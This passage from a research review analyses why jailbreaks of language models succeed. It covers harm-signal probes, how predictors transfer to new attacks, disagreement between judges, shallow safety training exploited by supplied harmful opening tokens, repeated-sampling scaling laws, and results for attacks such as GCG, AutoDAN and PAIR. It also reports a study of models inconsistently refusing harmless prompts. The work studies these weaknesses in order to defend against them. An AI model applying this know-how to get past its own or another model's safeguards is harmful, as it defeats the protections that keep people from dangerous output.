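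These classifiers show that information about the outcome exists before the model writes anything, but not that this information reflects a conflict. A classifier could reach 0.930 by detecting strong competition between helpfulness and refusal, a missing refusal signal, or a topic on which the model is poorly trained.

### How far the reversal extends

The main result depends on 27 successes. Three of the five wrappers produced two successes each, and only about 15% of the pairs behind the AUROC of 0.220 compare prompts with the same wrapper. The AUROC rose to 0.333 after the researchers subtracted each wrapper's average score, so part of the reversal comes from differences between wrappers. Successful attacks had a lower average score than failed ones under all five wrappers, but under one of them the difference was just 0.03.

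Randomness in the model's answers doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they defined success.

The results differed for two other target models. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 10 of the wrapped harmful goals, and the score computed from Qwen itself had an AUROC of 0.078. Mistral-7B answered 70 of them, and the score computed from Mistral itself had an AUROC of 0.470, close to chance.

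Luo and colleagues point out that Mistral had already answered 68 of the plain requests, so the wrappers hardly changed its success rate. Mistral's results are therefore uninformative about how a wrapper turns a refusal into an answer. But 70 successes and 30 failures should have been enough to detect a reversal as strong as Llama's, and the confidence interval of 0.345 to 0.598 excludes a reversal that strong. A harm signal may predict outcomes only in models that have learned to act on it.

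The researchers also ran seven published attacks against Llama. The table gives the results as judged separately by Llama Guard 3 and by Qwen3-14B, a general chat model following written instructions.

| Attack | Success rate, Llama Guard | Success rate, Qwen3 | AUROC, Llama Guard | AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17% | 9% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% | 14% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
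| TAP | 16% | 6% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| PAIR | 52% | 7% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Best-of-N | 94% | 26% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 18% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The reversal is clear for GCG and AutoDAN under both judges. For PAIR and Many-shot the score is close to chance. Six of the 14 AUROCs have confidence intervals entirely below 0.5, and none has an interval entirely above it. The AUROCs are not independent, because the attacks share a pool of 200 goals. Some are also based on very few successes, such as three for TAP under Qwen3.

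The evidence suggests that a high harm score does not indicate a successful attack on these models. The score ranges from uninformative to misleading, depending on the model and the attack.

### Was the refusal outvoted or never triggered?

In the audit, successful attacks on Llama had weaker harm signals than failed ones. At first sight, this fits mismatched generalization better than competing objectives. Under mismatched generalization, safety training has little effect on how the model responds to some prompts, so those prompts should produce weaker harm signals and succeed more often. If attacks instead succeeded because a tendency to comply outweighed a strong harm signal, we might expect their harm signals to be at least as strong as those of failed attacks.

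The filter results support this reading, since most successful attacks scored in the same range as ordinary requests. At the 5% setting, 23 of the 27 successful attacks scored below the threshold, as did about 94% of harmless prompts.

However, a simple model of conflict predicts the same ranking. Suppose a model complies whenever its tendency to help is stronger than its tendency to refuse. Four prompts produce refusal tendencies of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a wrapper produces a tendency to help of 2.5 on each. The first two attacks succeed and the others fail. Every success has a weaker refusal signal than every failure, so the AUROC of the refusal signal is zero, even though both tendencies are active on all four prompts.

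To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to measure the absolute strength of the refusal tendency and, separately, the tendency to help. The harm score measures neither. Of the 73 attacks that produced no harmful answer, 42 also scored below the threshold, so the score failed to detect much of what stopped them. A low harm score therefore cannot establish that a prompt failed to trigger the model's safety training.

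Luo and colleagues offer a third possibility, that wrapping weakens the features a harm detector uses and separately changes the processes that determine whether the model complies. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiment does not identify a causal path.

### Harm signals under different kinds of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) offer more support for the conflict account in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open models, including two sizes of Vicuna. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then took the average difference between the hidden states for the two versions. They used this direction to measure how strongly the model represented a prompt as harmful at the end of the instruction.

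Successful jailbreaks usually looked less harmful than the same requests without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B, another open chat model. This agrees with the general drop in Luo and colleagues' scores. It is also compatible with the earlier finding that many successful jailbreaks still have a positive harmfulness score, since a score can fall and stay positive.

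But how much each type of jailbreak reduced the signal did not match how often it succeeded. The "poems" type was among those that reduced the signal most, yet it succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna-13B. On Qwen1.5-14B, a role-play prompt reduced the signal comparatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests.

Ball and colleagues suggest two explanations for attacks that succeed while the harm signal stays fairly strong. Detecting the harm may not trigger a refusal, which they classify as mismatched generalization. Or the tendency to follow instructions may dominate even though the model detects the harm, as competing objectives would predict.

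They tried to test the second explanation on Vicuna-13B by constructing a helpfulness direction. It moved opposite to harmfulness and refusal, but they could not draw a definite conclusion about how jailbreaks change the balance. A test of conflict must be able to show helpfulness and refusal rising together, and a direction that mostly mirrors harmfulness could not show that.

Their harmfulness analysis also used only successful jailbreaks. It compared attack types with different success rates, but it didn't compare successful and failed prompts of the same type.

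### Predictors that fail on new attacks

A predictor of jailbreak success would be more useful, and stronger evidence for a general cause such as conflict, if it also worked on new kinds of attack. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), using 10,800 attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained classifiers to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. HarmBench, an automated judge, labeled which attempts succeeded.

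When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate on two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so random guessing would have been 50% accurate.

This test does not rule out the shortcut that Luo and colleagues checked for, in which a classifier predicts success by recognising the jailbreak method. Success rates differed greatly between methods. On Gemma, for example, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 35%. If half the prompts came from a method that succeeds 80% of the time and half from one that succeeds 20% of the time, a classifier that only recognised the method would be 80% accurate.

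Kirch and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on data that left out one of the ten most successful jailbreak methods at a time. Accuracy on the missing method often fell below chance, and the mean was typically under 70%. Only a few classifiers exceeded 80%. Results were consistently better for Ministral, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning. Using more complex classifiers did not solve the problem of low accuracy on methods missing from the training data.

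Some of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold. If a new attack shifts every score upwards, a classifier can label nearly all the prompts as successes and still rank them correctly. Luo and colleagues found that fixed thresholds became unreliable before rankings did when they changed the source of the prompts, though they were testing for harmful intent, not jailbreak success. An AUROC for each missing method would help separate threshold errors from ranking errors.

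Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features. They found that shifting the models' hidden states in the direction their classifiers associated with success or failure changed how often the models complied, so at least some of these features affect the outcome. They acknowledge that their classifiers may have missed a feature shared by the different jailbreaks.

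Ball and colleagues seem to have found such a shared feature. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a vector by averaging the difference between the hidden states with and without the jailbreak text. They then subtracted each vector from the hidden states during successful attacks of every type. Each vector cut the average success rate from 100% to below 14%, compared with 57% to 71% for a random vector. The vectors worked across both of Wei and colleagues' categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

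The two studies tested different things. Ball and colleagues' vectors represent the difference between a jailbreak prompt and a plain request, and subtracting them can restore a refusal regardless of what prevented it. Kirch and colleagues' classifiers have to distinguish jailbreak prompts that succeed from those that fail. Jailbreaks could share an effect on refusal while the details that determine success differ between methods.

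Because transfer is poor, a high AUROC on one family of attacks does not show that a measure of conflict will work on others. Luo and colleagues' AUROC of 0.875 on an unseen wrapper is encouraging, but all five wrappers are short fixed texts, which are much more alike than GCG and a role-play prompt. They explicitly do not claim that their classifier would transfer between such different attacks.

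### How the judge changes the result

Testing whether a measure predicts jailbreak success requires labeling which jailbreaks succeeded, and judges often disagree about those labels. In Luo and colleagues' audit, Llama Guard labeled 27 of Llama's answers to wrapped prompts as successes, but Qwen3 gave the same label to only 14 of them. Across all of Llama's answers to wrapped prompts, the two judges agreed on 87%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. For Mistral, they agreed on only 66%, with a kappa of 0.39.

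The harm score's AUROC was 0.220 under both judges, so the reversal did not depend on the judge. The AUROC of the classifier trained on outcomes fell from 0.930 to 0.883 under Qwen3, and with only 14 successes the researchers could no longer tell whether the classifier predicted anything beyond each wrapper's success rate. They did not have people check the labels.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The harder dataset has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None is an outright refusal, and people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published accuracy, F1 and error rates imply these approximate counts for three of the judges.

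| Judge | Answers labelled successful | Correct | Wrong | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench's judge | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 |

JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal, then rates how convincing and specific the answer is. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict.

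JailbreakBench's judge gives a success rate of 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, because many of its false alarms and misses cancel out. But 30 of its 85 "success" labels are wrong. Researchers might not notice this if they report only a success rate, but they would be relying on many incorrect labels when studying which attacks succeed.

The effect on an AUROC is easy to calculate if the judge's errors have nothing to do with the score. Let A be the AUROC under correct labels, α the share of labelled successes that are really failures, and β the share of labelled failures that are really successes. Then

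observed AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − α − β)

For JailbreakBench's judge, α is 30/85 and β is 18/245, so a measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.67. With JADES, the figure would be about 0.75. Unrelated errors of this kind pull the result towards 0.5 but cannot move it past 0.5 unless α and β add up to more than 1, so they could not have produced Llama's reversal.

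Judging errors that depend on the request could explain the result. Borderline questions have weak harm signals, so a judge that counts harmless answers to them as successes would make successful attacks appear to have weaker harm signals than they do. Qwen3's stricter labels gave the same AUROC as Llama Guard's, which makes this explanation less likely, though two automated judges might share the mistake.

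Mu found that JADES agreed with people most often on both datasets, with 92.3% accuracy on the larger one and 95.2% on the harder one. The larger dataset comes from the paper that introduced JADES, which could favour JADES, but the harder one comes from the paper behind a competing judge. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same underlying language model, so this is more a comparison of their methods than of the versions other researchers have used.

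The comparison doesn't include separate results for each type of attack. Those would matter because if a judge makes more false alarms on one attack, a measure that only detects that attack could appear to predict success. Mu also didn't test Llama Guard or a list of refusal phrases, the method used to calculate the success rates published with the Competitive Index and the reward gap.

Kirch and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the success rates measured by the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges across different sets of answers. That supports using either judge to compare attacks. But similar success rates do not guarantee correct labels for individual answers, as JailbreakBench's judge shows.

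### The test that the Competitive Index lacks

Liu et al. do not report how well the Competitive Index separates successful attacks from failed ones. Luo et al., Kirch et al. and Ball et al. did not test the index, and it is unclear whether another team has.

For Vicuna under AutoDAN, the counts inferred earlier were 91 high index values and 60 successes among 110 prompts. If every success had a high index, using a high index to predict success would give a modest AUROC of roughly 0.69. If every failure had one, the AUROC would be roughly 0.34, which is below chance and would mean that a high index was associated with failure.

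The index almost never rose for Gemma under AutoDAN, so the same calculation gives an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, which is close to chance. These ranges assume that the published percentages describe the same prompts, and they don't account for differences among index values on the same side of the cut-off.

A proper test would put matched harmful and harmless goals inside the same jailbreak texts, as in Luo and colleagues' audit, and keep the system prompt the same. Researchers would record the Candidate Count before the model writes its first token, then let it answer without added defences. They would sample several answers to each prompt and use at least two judges already checked against human labels.

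The main result would be the AUROC for predicting success among the harmful prompts, calculated separately for each model and attack. With 60 successes and 50 failures, as for Vicuna, a count unrelated to success would give an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. Liu and colleagues may therefore already have had enough data to detect a strong relationship.

Testing the index on the harmless goals would show whether it responds only to the jailbreak text. AED needs the same check. Researchers should also compare the count with refusal log-odds, the probability of the top token and each attack's average success rate. If the index predicted success no better than that average, it would add nothing to knowing which attack someone had used.

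AUROC alone could be misleading for a true measure of conflict. Such a measure should be highest when the tendencies to help and to refuse are evenly matched and the model answers about half the time. If every attack in a test has a success rate between 0% and 50%, the attacks with the most conflict succeed most often, so the AUROC should be above 0.5. If the rates are between 50% and 100%, the attacks with the most conflict succeed least often, and even a perfect measure would have an AUROC below 0.5.

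Researchers should therefore also plot the index against each prompt's success rate over repeated runs. A peak near 50% would support the claim that the index measures conflict. A steady rise would mean that the index helps predict success but doesn't necessarily measure conflict, and a flat line would mean that it doesn't help predict success.

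## Causes of jailbreak success other than a conflict of objectives

A jailbreak can succeed without a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, so even a perfect measure of conflict would miss some jailbreaks. For example, safety training may never have covered that kind of input, or an attacker may have sampled enough answers to get a harmful one. In such cases, existing measures may correctly give a low reading or falsely indicate a conflict.

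### Inputs outside the safety training

Mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues' second hypothesis, requires a gap between what a model understands and what its safety training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps, arguing that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it gained in pretraining. If so, safety training would make existing patterns of refusal more likely on familiar kinds of prompt without removing the ability to write harmful text.

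This argument is indirect because it extends findings about reasoning training to refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues found low rates of unsafe answers for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B, which shows that a model can learn to resist fixed jailbreak texts. But those texts are well known, and the developers may have trained on them, so the result is little evidence of how the models would respond to unfamiliar inputs.

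On an unfamiliar input, refusal log-odds should be very low and the reward gap near zero, but the cause can't be identified from either measurement. The Competitive Index may even rise, since Chen and colleagues found that enciphered text made a Llama model less certain how to begin its response.

### Safety training that changes only the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes safety training as shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model had no safety training, but its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

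The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by making the first few words of a refusal likely. To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

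Training can make a harmful answer much less likely by changing only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, while the rest of the answer still follows the first token with a probability of 0.8. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, but if the first token does appear, the rest is as likely as before.

Qi and colleagues trace models' reliance on an opening refusal to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers that the chat model wrote itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would write after a different opening.

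The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, often with responses that began a harmful answer and then refused. The table shows how often each version of the model gave a harmful answer when the researchers supplied the answer's first tokens.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
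| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

GCG's success rate on the same kind of request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, while the model's score on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. About half of the extra safety examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful beginning, so some of the improvement against GCG may come from additional safety training of any kind.

These findings suggest a different interpretation of prefix injection, one of Wei and colleagues' main examples of competing objectives. If safety training hardly changed the later tokens, then once the model has begun to comply, it has little remaining tendency to refuse that its pretraining would need to outweigh. Under both accounts, the instruction to comply conflicts with a strong tendency to refuse at the first token. After that, the failure looks more like mismatched generalization, because the partial answer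 is an input that safety training did not cover.

Refusal log-odds at the first token cannot reveal this weakness. They can be very high on a plain request even if the model would readily continue a harmful answer once it had started one. The reward gap has a similar problem because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

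In a shallowly trained model, the terms for the first few tokens make up most of the gap. If an attacker supplies those tokens, the remaining gap is close to zero.

Shallow training is also a problem for AED, because a shallowly trained model is unlikely to abandon a harmful partial answer even when the prompt is removed.

### Whether safety training is still shallow

Qi and colleagues tested models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026), from October, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues instead of measuring this again across those models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously finds the evidence compatible with shallow training in selected models and settings, and adds that this does not mean that safety as a whole is an added filter.

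The concentration in early tokens may follow from how models learn. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model already finds the later tokens of a refusal fairly predictable. Training on an example answer pushes up each correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.02 for the first token of a refusal and 0.99 for a later one, 1 − p is 0.98 for the first and 0.01 for the later one, so the push on the first is 98 times as large.

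Their theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. At that probability, the push from training is still half its maximum, and the theorem's upper limit on learning at later tokens no longer rules anything out. Predictability probably explains only part of the concentration.

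Safety training can affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly three models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard direct preference optimization and 9.0 after training in stages. Even the standard method had some effect at these positions, so depth is a matter of degree. Lyu and colleagues add that a deeper refusal is not sufficient, because a model can still give a harmful answer after a long refusal.

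*ShallowDefend* instead moves the decision to after the model has written an assessment of the conversation. Training has the greatest effect near the token that states the decision. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so safety still depends heavily on one point in the text. A Candidate Count or refusal log-odds measured at the first token would describe how the assessment begins, not whether the model is about to refuse.

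A model may also recognise harm long after it has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers and read the hidden states at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, and the signal was much clearer at the marker than at the last word the model had written. Shallow training may therefore limit a model's behaviour more than its ability to recognise harm, and a measure based on ordinary next-token probabilities would miss the difference.

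### Success through repeated sampling

A model that almost always refuses a request will eventually answer it if someone asks often enough. If each attempt has an independent probability q of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each attempt has a success probability q of 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and above 99% after 500. If every opening that isn't a refusal led to a harmful answer, this request would have refusal log-odds of +4.6. A measure of conflict would correctly show that refusal is much more likely than compliance, but the attack would still succeed with enough attempts. Log-odds are still useful here because they indicate how many attempts an attacker needs. At +4.6, an even chance of success takes 69 attempts, and at +9.2 it takes about 6,900.

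Requests differ in q, which changes how success grows across a whole test set. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, start from the probability P that a single answer to a given prompt is safe. The share of prompts that survive k samples is the average of Pᵏ. Under their assumptions, for large k this is approximately

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest value P can approach, ν describes how rare prompts near that value are, and C is a constant.

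If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and survival falls slowly, as a power of k. For example, if P is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1% of prompts survive 99 samples. If P is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, survival falls exponentially and only about 0.00003% survive. Halder and colleagues found that P was close to 1 for most prompts on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without an attack, but had an upper limit of about 0.9 under GCG. An attack can therefore greatly increase the success of repeated sampling even if the model still refuses nine times out of ten.

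### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates two sources of chance. The study sampled answers to many randomly altered copies of each harmful request. For one altered copy, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

The base alignment α is the same for every copy of a request. The barrier η varies randomly between copies, and T is the sampling temperature. Each request also has a susceptibility β, and the average barrier across its copies is 1/β, so more susceptible requests have lower barriers on average. The model is named after the physics of particles that escape from traps by chance. Five numbers describe a chat model under a given kind of alteration: the average and spread of α, the average and spread of log β, and the correlation between α and log β.

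The fitted averages imply very different patterns for two models. The last two rows show the formula's results for a request with average values at a temperature of 1.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.47 | 2.68 |
| Average log β | −1.97 | 0.91 |
| Highest success rate any copy can reach | 63% | 6.9% |
| Success rate for the median copy | 0.4% | 5.2% |

For Gemma, most altered copies of a request are about equally likely to succeed, and success depends mainly on chance in sampling. For Llama, most copies almost never succeed, but a few succeed often. A single measurement of refusal log-odds on the original request could therefore predict jailbreak success fairly well for Gemma but poorly for Llama. Biroli set the strength of the alterations separately for each model, so the table doesn't show which model is safer.

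Some of this apparently random variation is predictable. A linear predictor that used the hidden state at the last token of the altered prompt explained 67% of the variation in log success rates between copies of the same request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It explained 76% on Llama and 19% on Gemma, where there was less real variation to explain. The predictor may be detecting something other than a conflict, as may the classifiers that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes.

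Biroli fitted the statistical model on up to 100 copies per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 copies. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier statistical model.

Biroli disputes both growth patterns that Halder and colleagues describe. In the Qwen data, the exponent of the supposed power law kept rising, from 0.1 at two copies to above 2 at several hundred. The exponential phase could come from the limited size of the test set. Once an attack has succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve depends only on that request, and the survival of a single request always falls exponentially. When Biroli used more requests, the exponential phase began later, as it should if the test set's size is the cause.

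The objection applies to any finite test set, but it does not establish what happens under GCG. Biroli's model covers only copies altered independently at random, and all the tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Repeating Halder and colleagues' GCG experiments with larger sets of requests would show whether the exponential phase also moves under GCG.

### Twelve million answers and two judges

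Repeated sampling gives both the model and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Biroli had two automated judges label the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The success rate was 0.044 according to Granite Guardian and 0.003 according to HarmBench's judge. At those rates, a single request would need 16 samples for an even chance of at least one "success" under Granite Guardian and 231 under HarmBench's judge.

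In a blind check of 500 answers from a separate run on the same model, people found that 14% of the answers Granite Guardian had flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's judge. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a request that the model never answers still has a 76% chance of counting as jailbroken after 100 samples.

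The stricter judge is not better in every respect. Three of the 96 answers that both judges passed were harmful. Because both judges passed most answers, the human labels imply an overall rate of harmful answers of roughly 4%, close to Granite Guardian's figure. That estimate depends heavily on those three answers, but it suggests that Granite Guardian may get the overall rate about right while flagging mostly the wrong answers.

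The general shape of Biroli's model fitted the labels from both judges, but the fitted values differed greatly. The average base alignment was 1.81 under Granite Guardian and 4.70 under HarmBench's judge. Halder and colleagues also found that counting refusal phrases gave higher success rates than a model judge did. A researcher comparing a measure of conflict with success after many samples would need very accurate labels, since even a rare labelling error can decide the outcome.

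### Refusals that change with the wording

A model may also refuse one request and answer another that means the same thing. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, consisting of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. They ran the models at temperature zero, which removed almost all randomness from sampling.

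The confusion rate is based on comparing each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. A score is computed from differences in the tokens, in the probabilities the model gave those tokens, and in perplexity. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%.

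The hundredfold difference in rates between Mistral and Qwen exaggerates a small difference in their average scores, which were 0.737 and 0.670, because the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average. The score also rises as the refused and accepted prompts become less alike, which is odd for a measure of contradiction between near-identical requests.

The study used harmless prompts, so it shows inconsistent over-refusal rather than successful jailbreaks. The closest evidence for harmful requests is the variation between copies in the trap model. If refusal of harmful requests is also unstable, rewording a request could turn a refusal into an answer without increasing the model's tendency to help.

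Refusal log-odds might be +0.2 for one wording of a request and −0.2 for another. Both values suggest that refusing and answering are nearly balanced, yet at temperature zero the model may refuse one wording and answer the other. The log-odds could also change from +3 to −3 between wordings, which measuring a single wording would not reveal. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording the log-odds for every paraphrase and reporting the spread as well as the average.

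### When avoiding harm is a reason to answer

A harmful request presented as a dilemma could succeed because of the model's safety reasoning. Suppose someone asks how to force open a neighbour's door because they believe the neighbour has collapsed inside. A model trained to avoid harm has a reason to refuse, since an explanation could help a burglar, but also a reason to answer, since a refusal could leave an injured person without help. It has both reasons even if it gives no weight to pleasing the user.

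In this case, refusal log-odds near zero would look like a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, although much of the conflict would be within the aim of avoiding harm. If helpfulness and harmlessness were scored separately, the two answers might get almost equal harmlessness scores, but that would also happen if the reward model had failed to detect the danger.

Changing the stakes would help separate these explanations. If the log-odds fall when the neighbour may be injured but not when the user has left an umbrella inside, the model's assessment of harm has probably changed. The judge would also have to distinguish an answer that discusses the dilemma from one that supplies the means, because only the second complies with the harmful request.

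### Whether a jailbroken answer is helpful

A jailbroken model's answer may be of little use, even though the competing objectives hypothesis treats a jailbreak as helpfulness overriding refusal. The quality of harmful instructions is hard to check, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse biology questions and mathematics problems with known answers. Their three methods of inducing refusals included a system prompt forbidding the topic and fine-tuning on refusals.

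The third relied on the model's own safety training. The researchers reworded school mathematics problems to mention harmful things, so a question about counting apples might become one about counting bombs. They also wrote a version with harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in this harmless version. This helps to separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of the strange wording.

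Eight kinds of attack then tried to restore the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy before refusal training

The second accuracy counts only prompts that the model did not refuse, so a failed attack doesn't raise the tax. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, the tax was 91%, so its accuracy fell to about 8%. The largest drop in the study was 92%.

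Among the other attacks, adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt restored the answers without reducing accuracy, and fine-tuning and many-shot attacks largely preserved it. The model therefore had not lost its ability when it learned to refuse. An attack's success rate was not clearly linked to how much it reduced accuracy, and the loss was not consistently smaller for larger models or easier problems.

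Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the harmful-sounding problems because of its own safety training. PAIR and a related attack got it to answer more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy fell by at most 26%. This is the most realistic of the tests, and it suggests that the 92% drop in accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when an attack overcomes a model's ordinary safety training.

An attack may lower accuracy by making the question harder to follow, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a remaining tendency to refuse interferes with the answer. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but the added context could still distract the model answering it. They cite earlier work in which jailbreak techniques reduced accuracy on ordinary exam questions, where there was no refusal to overcome. Applying each attack to the same model before its refusal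 training would measure this effect directly.

An attack with a high jailbreak tax, meaning a large relative drop in the model's accuracy, can still be harmful. Unlike a mathematics answer, which is either right or wrong, harmful advice can be dangerous even if parts of it are wrong. An attacker can also sample several answers and check them. But the tax changes which attacks matter most. With an original accuracy of 93.9%, an attack that succeeds 95% of the time with a tax of 91% gives a correct answer on 8% of attempts, while one that succeeds 20% of the time with no tax does so on 19%.

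Refusal log-odds indicate only whether the model is likely to start answering, so they can be equally low before a correct solution and before a confident mistake. Even a conflict measure that predicted every refusal would not show that the model had become more helpful.
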